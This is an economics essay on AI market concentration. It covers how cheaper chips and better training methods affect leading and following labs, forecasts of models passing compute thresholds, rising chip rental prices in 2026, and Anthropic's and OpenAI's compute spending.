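In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib expect the market to stay open. They argue that the cost of training relative to the market matters more than the absolute cost. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's users and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025.

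It is right to compare the size of the market with the minimum cost, but the number of labs the market can support grows only with the square root of that ratio. On those figures, OpenAI has about $8 billion left before paying for training. If it had a third of the market, all labs together would have about $24 billion, and a minimum cost of $1 billion would leave room for four labs. The $1 billion also excludes most of what a lab spends on research. However, labs invest for the market they expect in later years, which could be far larger.

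Goldstein and Salib's other main argument is that followers can compete cheaply. They cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of training to a given level of performance every eight months. They compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track fell that fast, so that a second railway could soon afford to compete with the first. They add that large increases in compute bring only modest gains in performance, so a lab can come close to the frontier for much less than the leaders spend.

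In the contest model, this amounts to assuming that F is the cost of a fixed capability and that β is low. At β = 0.5, a prize of $100 billion and an F of $4 billion support thirteen labs instead of five. The model by He and colleagues implies the opposite, because in that model a small lead in performance is enough to take the market. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much customers will pay for a slightly better AI model.

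Cheap followers also affect how much the leaders can earn. Goldstein and Salib argue that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a harsher case in which open-weight rivals push prices down towards the cost of serving customers, while the cost of developing models stays enormous. If halving chip prices also strengthened followers enough to halve the prize, a fixed-compute F of $2 billion would still support only five frontier labs, though each would spend $8 billion instead of $16 billion.

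Established labs can also influence entry to some extent. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyzes a market in which a newcomer sees the established developer's price before deciding whether to pay a fixed cost of entry. The newcomer enters only if it expects to win the customer and recover that cost. The more open the established developer has been, the more attractive the newcomer's model is. A low early price helps the established developer instead, because it encourages use, and the developer learns from that use how to serve the customer better. An established lab could therefore use some of its savings from cheaper chips to lower early prices and discourage entry.

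So far, market concentration has fallen while training costs have risen. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized firms to five. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, though the four largest firms still held 81 percent of the market. The decline fits a market whose prize has grown at least as fast as the cost of entry. The paper classes the market as moderately concentrated, but the index is still above 1,800, the threshold US competition authorities adopted in 2023 for highly concentrated markets. The shares also include companies selling cheaper models that are behind the frontier, so the number of labs competing to build the best model could have stayed the same.

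## What the same price cut gives leaders and followers

In the contest model, reaching a certain quality is different from matching the best available AI model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023; published at AAAI in 2025) draw a similar distinction in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, without modelling the market. They ask how much performance each developer gets for its money, and how that changes as compute gets cheaper.

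### The access effect and the performance effect

In their framework, money becomes performance in two steps. A developer spends i dollars on b operations of compute, which produce a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Here f_h is hardware price-performance and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance the developer's methods get from a given amount of compute. Pilz and colleagues call the combination, p = f_a(f_h(i)), compute investment efficiency, or compute efficiency for short. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a.

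Performance here means something researchers can measure directly, such as loss. A capability is something the model can do, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear suddenly once performance passes some level.

When compute efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. This is the access effect. Each developer also gets more performance from the same budget, which is the performance effect. On a graph of performance against spending, the access effect is the horizontal distance between the old and new curves, and the performance effect is the vertical distance.

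Pilz and colleagues give the example of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Most of that 200-fold drop probably came from better algorithms. They report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which alone would have cut the cost to about $250 by 2021, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months, a reduction of about 40-fold over four years.

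Large investors reach new capabilities first because performance rises with spending in the same way for every developer. The developer that spends most therefore has the best model and is the first to reach the performance a new capability requires. A gain in efficiency raises everyone's performance without changing their ranking. This reasoning assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from the gain, and that they can use only models they have trained themselves.

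### Three budgets

Suppose three developers have training budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million. They use the chips from the earlier example, and the price of a chip-hour falls from $2 to $1. Suppose also that three capabilities take 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP to reach with current methods.

| Budget | Compute at $2 | Compute at $1 | Line newly crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 |
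| $100 million | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 |
| $10 million | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 |

Before the price cut, only the largest developer could afford the 10^26 capability, which cost $139 million. It now costs $69 million, so the $100 million developer can afford it too. Meanwhile, the largest developer reaches the 10^27 capability, which nobody had before.

After the price cut, the largest developer still has ten times as much compute as the middle one and a hundred times as much as the smallest. If the pattern in Amodei's invented coding scores holds for one more tenfold increase, the three models solve 80, 60 and 40 percent of the tasks before the cut and 86, 66 and 46 percent afterwards. Each developer gains six points, so the gaps stay at 20. A newcomer still needs $1 billion to match the best model.

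Followers with fixed budgets do eventually reach the leader's old models. If the leader's budget is k times as large as the follower's, and compute efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the follower takes

log k ÷ log g

years to afford a model that the leader can train today. With a tenfold difference in budgets and chips improving by 49 percent a year, the current rate according to Epoch AI, that is about 5.8 years. With the fourfold annual gain that Amodei guessed for hardware and methods combined, it is about 20 months. Faster progress shortens the wait, but the leader's own compute efficiency improves tenfold in the meantime, so the gap in compute is as wide as before. Real followers often catch up in less than a year, which cheaper chips alone can't explain unless their budgets are much closer to the leaders'.

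The gap widens if the leader also spends more. If it triples its compute after the price cut, as in the first section's example, its bill rises to $1.5 billion and it has fifteen times as much compute as the $100 million developer. Its lead in the coding example then grows from 20 points to almost 24. The $100 million developer still gains the 10^26 capability.

Pilz and colleagues think this is closer to what has happened. They note that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors, and they expect the leaders to extend their lead at least in the near future. Their framework explains why a price cut may do little for newcomers at the frontier, but because it takes each developer's spending as given, it doesn't address whether the cut makes leaders spend more.

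### When the gap closes or widens

Performance can reach a ceiling. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute has almost nothing left to gain on that task. A ceiling can also be practical. For example, a voice-controlled device with a fixed set of commands doesn't become more useful when its model gets better at recognising rare words. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, further price cuts help only the followers, and the gap closes. Ordinary diminishing returns may have a similar but weaker effect. Pilz and colleagues cite research suggesting that most AI applications are still far from any technical ceiling.

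Even then, a leader can keep its customers after losing its technical advantage. Google, for example, built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching to an equally good rival less convenient. Early profits can also pay for a scale of operation that smaller companies can't match.

The leader benefits when a small gain in performance makes a model much more useful. Language models trained with little compute struggle to write coherent sentences, and nobody can sell a chatbot until its model can write them. In the three-budget example, the 10^27 capability might open a new market. The $100 million developer could not enter until compute became another seven times cheaper, which would take almost five years at the current rate of chip improvement. Until then, the leader would have little or no competition.

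Small leads also matter a lot when customers use AI to beat one another. A trading firm gains by being slightly faster than other traders, and a law firm gains by having slightly better arguments than its opponent. A leading lab could dominate these markets with only slightly better models, much as in the contest model when a lab's chance of winning depends strongly on its compute.

Secret methods can widen the gap more than cheaper chips do. Anyone who buys chips benefits when their price falls, although companies that design their own, such as Google, may benefit more. A new training method helps only the developers who know about it. If the $1 billion developer finds a way to get twice as much from its compute and keeps it secret, its effective advantage over the $100 million developer grows from ten times to twenty. Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture,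 data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread when employees change companies, information leaks, or other researchers make the same discovery.

Recent evidence suggests that training methods matter a great deal at the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates had typically been too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. If it does, a rival with the same chips and budget would end up with a weaker model.

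Leaders can also give away their advantage by releasing a model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. Others can then use a model they couldn't have afforded to train. Many influences pull in different directions, and Heim and Pilz write in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that it is "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve.

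### Dangerous capabilities and defences

Pilz and colleagues are more concerned with safety than competition. They expect the largest investors to be the first to develop most dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems or helping design biological weapons. Smaller developers then acquire the same capabilities as compute efficiency improves, even if the leaders never release their models.

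In the three-budget example, suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can attack ordinary software, and one trained with 10^27 FLOP can attack well-defended systems. At $2 per chip-hour, only the largest developer can afford to train the weaker model, and none can afford the stronger one. At $1, the middle developer can train a model that attacks ordinary software, and the largest can train one that attacks well-defended systems.

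The leader therefore has some time to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads, which Heim and Pilz call the critical period. A leader could use it to warn governments and to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The critical period is shorter when compute efficiency improves faster, as is the follower's wait in the three-budget example.

A better model helps the defender more in some fields than in others. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Near a performance ceiling, the leader's model may be no better than an attacker's, but the leader can still run many more copies.

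Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. On the chips in the example, that much compute costs about $140 at the original price. The cost of compute therefore gives the largest investors no head start with a model like this, though a developer would still need suitable data and expertise.

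For cyberattacks, the critical period already seems to be short. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This lag is much shorter than the wait in the three-budget example, perhaps because followers copy methods or have larger budgets.

Anthropic's disclosure has also raised doubts about plans to slow the spread of dangerous models by monitoring large computing clusters. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) argued that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train such models. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that newer methods would reduce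 this to about 10^26. These are guesses about one model, but they illustrate how the access effect can make a fixed compute limit less protective over time.

### Two ways to count models

Forecasts of the number of large models offer a rough test of the framework. Governments want such forecasts because some rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

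*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. In its median forecast, 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth in that number over the period.

The three-budget example has the same pattern. After the price cut, three developers are above 10^25 FLOP instead of two, and two are above 10^26 instead of one. But the number with at least a tenth of the leader's compute stays at two.

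Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a similar pattern. Its median projection for models above 10^26 FLOP rises from about 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030, but the projected number of new models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows by only 11 percent a year, to 11 in 2030. The estimate of 11 is very uncertain. Epoch AI calls the historical trend weak, and its other scenarios range from 3 models to 56.

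Kumar and Manning's figures exaggerate the contrast a little, because the count of models above 10^25 FLOP is cumulative and the count near the largest run is annual. Fifteen models a year would add up to 60 over four years. But the number of models above a fixed threshold does grow quickly as the frontier advances. Epoch AI found that only two models had been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, whereas developers released over 40 in 2023 alone.

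Actual counts also depend heavily on where one draws the line. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, gives these totals:

| Line | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 12 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 2 |
| At least a tenth of Grok-3's compute | 6 | 5 |

xAI's Grok-3 was the largest model on the list, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate, so the lower two rows could be missing some models, but all eight come from OpenAI and Google, which are already among the five developers in the last row.

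This list could suggest that entry is easy, because twelve developers had trained a model on the scale of GPT-4, when only OpenAI had done so in early 2023. It could also suggest that the frontier is nearly closed, because only five had come within a factor of ten of the largest run. Under some definitions, the answer is fixed in advance. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* classes a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, so a newcomer can join that group only by pushing another model out.

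Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 FLOP looks plausible so far. Developers had produced the 33 models at about 15 a year since GPT-4. Reaching 103 by the end of 2028 would take about 20 a year, and reaching 306 would take almost 80. Epoch AI identified another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out.

The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is harder to check because labs usually keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Two models were listed above that threshold in mid-2025, but one of them, Claude Opus 4, was included only on a speculative estimate. Epoch AI has since estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic now trains most of its models with less than 10^26 FLOP, the total may well be below the projection.

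The same disclosure shows why a FLOP threshold is a poor proxy for capability. With better methods, a developer can match GPT-4 using less than 10^25 FLOP, and a count of models above that threshold leaves that model out. Likewise, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP has less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute, so it doesn't count as close to the largest run even if it is one of the best models in the world.

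## How much of the rise in training compute came from cheaper chips

Developers have passed thresholds such as 10^25 FLOP partly by using better chips and partly by spending more money. Separating the two effects requires the growth rates of the compute used in the largest training runs, the cost of those runs, and the compute that a dollar spent on chips buys.

### Three growth rates

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost trend from 45 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The amortised cost of the final run, including energy, grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The growth rate is 2.6-fold a year if calculated from public rental prices and 2.5-fold if calculated from the purchase price of the whole cluster. Their cost estimate for any one model could be off by a factor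 of three or four, but the trend is more reliable.

On average, chips made up 44 percent of a run's cost, other server parts 29 percent, the network between servers 17 percent and energy 9 percent. These shares exclude the cost of the building that houses the servers.

The forecast of billion-dollar runs by 2027 extends the same trend. GPT-4's training run cost $40 million in the 2024 estimates, and four more years of growth at 2.4 times per year would bring the largest run to about $1.3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $700 million on the first section's assumptions ($2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation). The forecast was therefore reasonable for the largest runs, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models would cost less than $140 million on the same assumptions.

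Epoch AI's dashboard, last updated in November 2026, shows faster growth. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, and training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. The cost figure isn't strictly comparable with the older one, which covers earlier years. Growth estimates also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI left two versions of the Go-playing system AlphaGo out of an earlier estimate of the compute trend because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them would have made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

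The third rate is the 49 percent annual improvement in chip performance per dollar, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. To calculate it, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided by what buyers paid, after adjusting for inflation. Chips that sell more count for more, so Nvidia dominates the average. Most chips keep a single price throughout the data, so the series reflects the arrival of better chips but mostly misses discounts on existing ones.

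### Dividing up the growth

Growth in price-performance and growth in spending multiply together to give growth in compute. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each factor gets a share of the total:

share from better price-performance = log 1.49 ÷ log 5 ≈ 25 percent

share from higher spending = log 3.5 ÷ log 5 ≈ 78 percent

Better chips explain about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending explains most of the rest. Given the confidence interval for price-performance, the chips' share could be anywhere from 19 to 31 percent. The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because 1.49 × 3.5 is 5.2 rather than 5.

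The compute trend starts in 2020, but the price-performance trend starts in 2023. For the earlier years, Cottier and colleagues used a price-performance improvement of about 38 percent a year, which would make the chips' share 20 percent. The division looks similar over a longer period. Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because spending increased.

Another way to divide the growth is by what happened inside the data centre. Epoch AI did this for large models released since 2018:

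| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27 percent |
| More chips per run | 1.69-fold | 41 percent |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 33 percent |

The 27 percent and the earlier 25 percent are close but measure different things. In this table, a chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much counts as progress, even though its price-performance is unchanged.

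Longer runs add to the amortised cost, but they don't require a larger cluster. If the lab in the first section's example could take 180 days instead of 90, it would need half as many chips, and its cluster would cost about $850 million instead of $1.7 billion. Longer runs have let labs increase training compute without an equal increase in upfront capital.

Longer training runs may soon stop adding to compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, frontier runs reach nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. To keep compute growing fivefold a year after that, labs would have to increase their spending on clusters about 3.4-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, even if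 price-performance kept improving by 49 percent a year. The capital needed to enter would then rise faster.

### What halving a price is worth

If the price of all compute halves once and a lab spends what it would have spent anyway, the lab gets twice as much compute from then on. But training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles every 5.2 months, so the price cut has the same effect as about five months of growth.

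Most price cuts lower only part of the cost of compute, because a lab also pays, directly or through its rent, for buildings, power and cooling. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60 percent of the lifetime cost.

That share comes from Epoch AI's model of a data centre that a large US cloud company owns and fills with Nvidia GB200 servers. The total cost, including the amortised upfront cost, is $8.5 billion a year. Under the model's assumptions, electricity accounts for only about $600 million of this. The total depends much more on how long the computing equipment lasts. It would be about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

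Estimates of the upfront cost alone give a similar breakdown. In Epoch AI's data on large AI data centres, the typical cost is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of the budget. Generators and turbines account for about 6 percent and transformers for about 5 percent.

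If server prices halve and nothing else changes, the lifetime cost of the data centre falls by 30 percent. The same money then buys 1.43 times as much compute, an increase equal to 2.7 months of growth in training compute.

The profit margin on Nvidia's chips is a smaller share still. Going by Cottier and colleagues' cost shares, chips make up about 60 percent of the price of a server and 36 percent of the data centre's lifetime cost. They also estimated that an H100 cost about $5,300 to manufacture and sold for $30,000 in 2023, so roughly 80 percent of the price was margin, out of which Nvidia has to pay for research and other expenses. If competition halved this margin, the chip would cost 40 percent less and the data centre 14 percent less.

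| Price cut | Fall in total cost | Compute per dollar | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute halves | 50 percent | 2.00 times | 5.2 |
| Servers halve | 30 percent | 1.43 times | 2.7 |
| Chips halve | 18 percent | 1.22 times | 1.5 |
| Nvidia's margin halves | 14 percent | 1.17 times | 1.2 |

The last row applies only to a lab that uses Nvidia's chips throughout. Nvidia received about 80 percent of the money spent on AI chips in late 2025, so the average saving across all buyers would be lower. Google, which pays close to production cost for its own chips, would save nothing on them. A lower Nvidia margin would help Nvidia's customers compete with Google, but it wouldn't help a newcomer compete with other Nvidia customers, who would get the same discount.

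A new generation of chips can save more than the table shows. If the new chips do more work per unit of electricity, the same building and power supply can support more compute, so building and power costs per FLOP also fall. A discount on existing chips doesn't reduce those costs.

These gains are also one-off, so a price cut would have to be repeated to matter as much as the yearly improvement in price-performance. At 49 percent, each year's improvement is worth about three months of growth in training compute.

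### Whether cheaper chips caused the spending

The calculation so far assumes that spending doesn't depend on chip prices. If cheaper chips led labs to spend more, as Amodei argues, part of the 78 percent is due to chip prices too.

In the single-lab model, a lab with a price elasticity of 2 would increase its spending by 49 percent a year in response to a 49 percent annual improvement in price-performance. That increase would explain about a third of the growth in training costs, measured in logarithms. At an elasticity of 1.25, spending would rise by about 10 percent a year, and at 0.67 it would fall by about 12 percent.

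For cheaper chips to explain all the growth in costs, the elasticity would have to be above 4. If value follows a power curve, each tenfold increase in compute would then make a model nearly six times as valuable. Efficiency gains in general are a more plausible explanation than chips alone. Amodei guessed that hardware and methods together improve efficiency fourfold a year. At that rate, an elasticity of 1.9 would be enough, but better methods would account for most of the growth.

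The timing of price changes offers another check. Price-performance barely improved until buyers switched to Blackwell chips, so if cheaper chips were the main reason for higher spending, one would expect spending to grow faster after the switch. Adding up the spending in Epoch AI's quarterly data gives the opposite result:

| Period | Performance per dollar | Chip spending per quarter | Compute bought per quarter |
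|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | 1.06 times | 7.1 times | 7.6 times |
| Mid-2024 to late 2025 | 2.4 times | 2.2 times | 5.3 times |

Quarterly spending rose from about $4 billion to $27 billion while price-performance barely changed, then to $60 billion while price-performance more than doubled. Annual spending also grew faster when price-performance improved less. It roughly tripled in 2024, when price-performance improved 23 percent, but grew only 1.6-fold in 2025, when price-performance improved a further 91 percent.

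If prices alone had driven these purchases, the elasticity would have been about 6.5 in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025. Buyers are unlikely to have become so much less sensitive to price in a single year. More likely, most of the 2023 and 2024 growth came from the rush to build AI products after ChatGPT's release, which would have happened even without cheaper chips.

Cheaper chips may have raised spending even though its growth slowed. Spending was growing from a very low base in 2023, and that growth was bound to slow at some point. Without Blackwell, it might have slowed more. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies may have started spending in 2023 partly because they expected better chips, and may still be responding to Blackwell in 2027. The data also cover all AI chips sold worldwide, including those used to serve customers, so spending on training could have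 changed differently.

Higher spending on AI could also make compute cheaper, because designing a new generation of chips has a large fixed cost and a bigger market gives Nvidia and its rivals more reason to pay it. Or a third factor, such as investors' growing confidence that AI will be profitable, could cause both the higher spending and the cheaper compute. In either case, spending rises while the price of compute falls, just as it would if cheaper chips made labs spend more.

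A better test would need a price change unrelated to demand. For example, it could compare how two similar labs' training budgets changed after only one of them got a discount. No such comparison is available for frontier labs, which rarely disclose their budgets or what they pay for chips.

Recent evidence from AI users also fits poorly with the idea that lower prices lead to higher spending. Phillips found that usage surged in 2026 as token prices fell, but that growth in AI spending slowed sharply because of the price cuts. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said the businesses that use AI most were slowing their spending the fastest. But these customers are buying finished models, and a lab competing for the frontier may well respond differently.

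### Renting compute in 2026

Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in 2025 and covers purchases only. Many developers rent, and for them compute became more expensive in 2026.

Short-term rents for the A100, H100 and B200, three successive generations of Nvidia chips, all rose by 15 to 20 percent in early 2026, after falling the year before. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who founded the price-tracking company Silicon Data, recalled people asking why anyone needed a price index when prices would keep falling forever.

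SemiAnalysis had found a similar turn in one-year H100 contracts, using a monthly survey of more than 100 companies that buy or sell compute. Demand grew so quickly that older chips stayed valuable, although most people in the industry had expected the H100 to become much cheaper to rent as Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, so they got no more compute per dollar than before, even though new chips offered about twice as much.

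Rents for newer chips kept rising later in the year. The spot price of renting a B200, the rate without a long contract, rose by 28 percent in the six months to November 2026, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Prices rose by 22 percent for 12-month contracts and 14 percent for 24-month contracts.

The excess supply that The Information reported at the end of November seems to contradict this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also wrote that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. But Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian report from early December, found that price indexes were still well above their level three months earlier. The index provider Ornn put the B200 at $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38, and SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62, up from $5.52. Ornn's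 head of markets described a small one-time dip after new US restrictions on Chinese customers' remote access to chips. SpaceX's reduced rent was still higher than either index, so the cut may reflect its high earlier price more than market conditions.

A B200 has a bit more than twice the H100's peak speed, so renting one at $6.62 an hour is equivalent, per unit of peak speed, to renting an H100 at about $2.90. SemiAnalysis' H100 contract price was $2.35 in March and $1.70 in October 2025. Spot prices and one-year contracts aren't directly comparable, and the B200 has advantages that peak speed doesn't capture, such as more memory. Still, on these figures, compute was no cheaper to rent at the end of 2026 than a year earlier, and probably cost more.

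The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. When price and quantity rise together, demand is usually growing faster than supply. So, at least in 2026, developers didn't need falling rents to use more compute.

A 28 percent increase in the spot price of B200s cancels nearly two months of growth in training compute at the frontier's pace for a company renting at that price. The increase probably hurt newcomers more than leaders. SemiAnalysis found that AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, often reserving tens of thousands of chips at a time, while smaller labs more often rent for one to three years. A leader that had reserved its chips in 2025 could keep training at the old price, while a newcomer that started renting in November 2026 had to pay the new one.

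## What labs spend on final runs and on everything else

Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute spending rose quickly while chips were getting cheaper, and kept rising after chip rental prices began to increase in 2026. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

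These rates are close to the 3.5-fold annual growth in the cost of frontier training runs, but a company's compute bill covers much more than final runs. A lab's bill could therefore quadruple every year while the cost of its final runs stayed the same. Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that the cost of most of its final runs has grown much more slowly than its bill.

### Anthropic's accounts

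In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus US companies file before selling shares to the public, and amended it a week later. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives second-quarter figures, and subtracting these from the half-year figures gives those for the first quarter. The third-quarter figures come from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

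| Quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion | 71 percent |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | 48 percent |
| Third | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | 58 percent |

Compute spending tripled between the first and third quarters, much faster than the long-run trend, and revenue grew even faster. Staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter, about a sixth as much as compute.

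Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, most of which probably came from the accounting effect that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, uses to explain an earlier $80 billion loss. As Anthropic's shares rose in value, it had to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, attributes the third-quarter loss largely to computing costs, but those can't be the main cause, because compute and staff together cost $11.6 billion, well below revenue. Mowshowitz puts the adjusted operating margin for that quarter at 11 percent, so Anthropic seems to be paying to stay at the frontier mostly out of sales.

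It has signed contracts for far more compute than it uses now. In the original S-1, its commitments for future compute and infrastructure totaled between $542 billion and $567 billion, and some of the contracts last 20 years. After the amendment, Rubio-Licht puts all expected spending at more than $895 billion, most of it on infrastructure, with about $448 billion to be spent before the end of 2030. Spending through 2030 would average roughly $105 billion a year, over two and a half times the third-quarter rate.

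OpenAI's plans are on a similar scale. In August 2026 it expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion, according to 龙's Chinese report on the two labs' contracts, *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. These totals are only a rough guide to what the labs will spend. Either side can cancel Anthropic's contract with SpaceX with 90 days' notice, for example, and both labs may sign more deals.

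The two labs' spending has also grown faster than the chip market. Worldwide spending on AI chips grew only 1.6-fold in 2025, but that figure includes many buyers who aren't trying to build the best model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. The leaders could therefore increase their spending quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and most of that increase wouldn't show up in industry-wide figures.

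### A buyer with a choice of chips

Anthropic can look for the cheapest compute because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to decide which jobs to run on which chips across several cloud providers. If one supplier offers more performance per dollar, Anthropic can move work there without waiting for Nvidia to cut its prices. A newcomer would have to build similar software before it could shop around as freely.

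Anthropic's bill still tripled in six months, so having a choice of suppliers evidently doesn't stop a leading lab's spending from growing. It's much harder to tell whether cheaper chips caused the growth. Nobody outside the company knows what Anthropic would have spent with only one supplier, and the bill might have been even higher. Its market was also growing quickly, with third-quarter revenue twelve times that of a year earlier, which would raise spending at any chip price.

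Part of the latest increase came from higher prices for compute rather than greater use of it. Dina reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which the company said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50 percent and Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, the third-quarter bill would have been about $8.2 billion at multi-year prices. Compute spending would then have grown by 47 percent from the second quarter, the same rate as revenue, so the premium would explain the whole increase in compute's share of revenue. Anthropic expects to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open.

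The timing of Anthropic's contracts is also hard to explain as a response to falling prices. According to 龙, Anthropic told investors in December 2025 that it would spend $180 billion renting servers by 2029. By September 2026, its deals over the previous 11 months could cost as much as $517 billion over about a decade. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods and the second includes chip purchases and data-centre leases. But Anthropic was clearly buying much more than it had planned while rents were mostly rising. 龙 attributes the buying to the sudden popularity of its products Claude Code and Cowork.

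### Final runs below 10^26 FLOP

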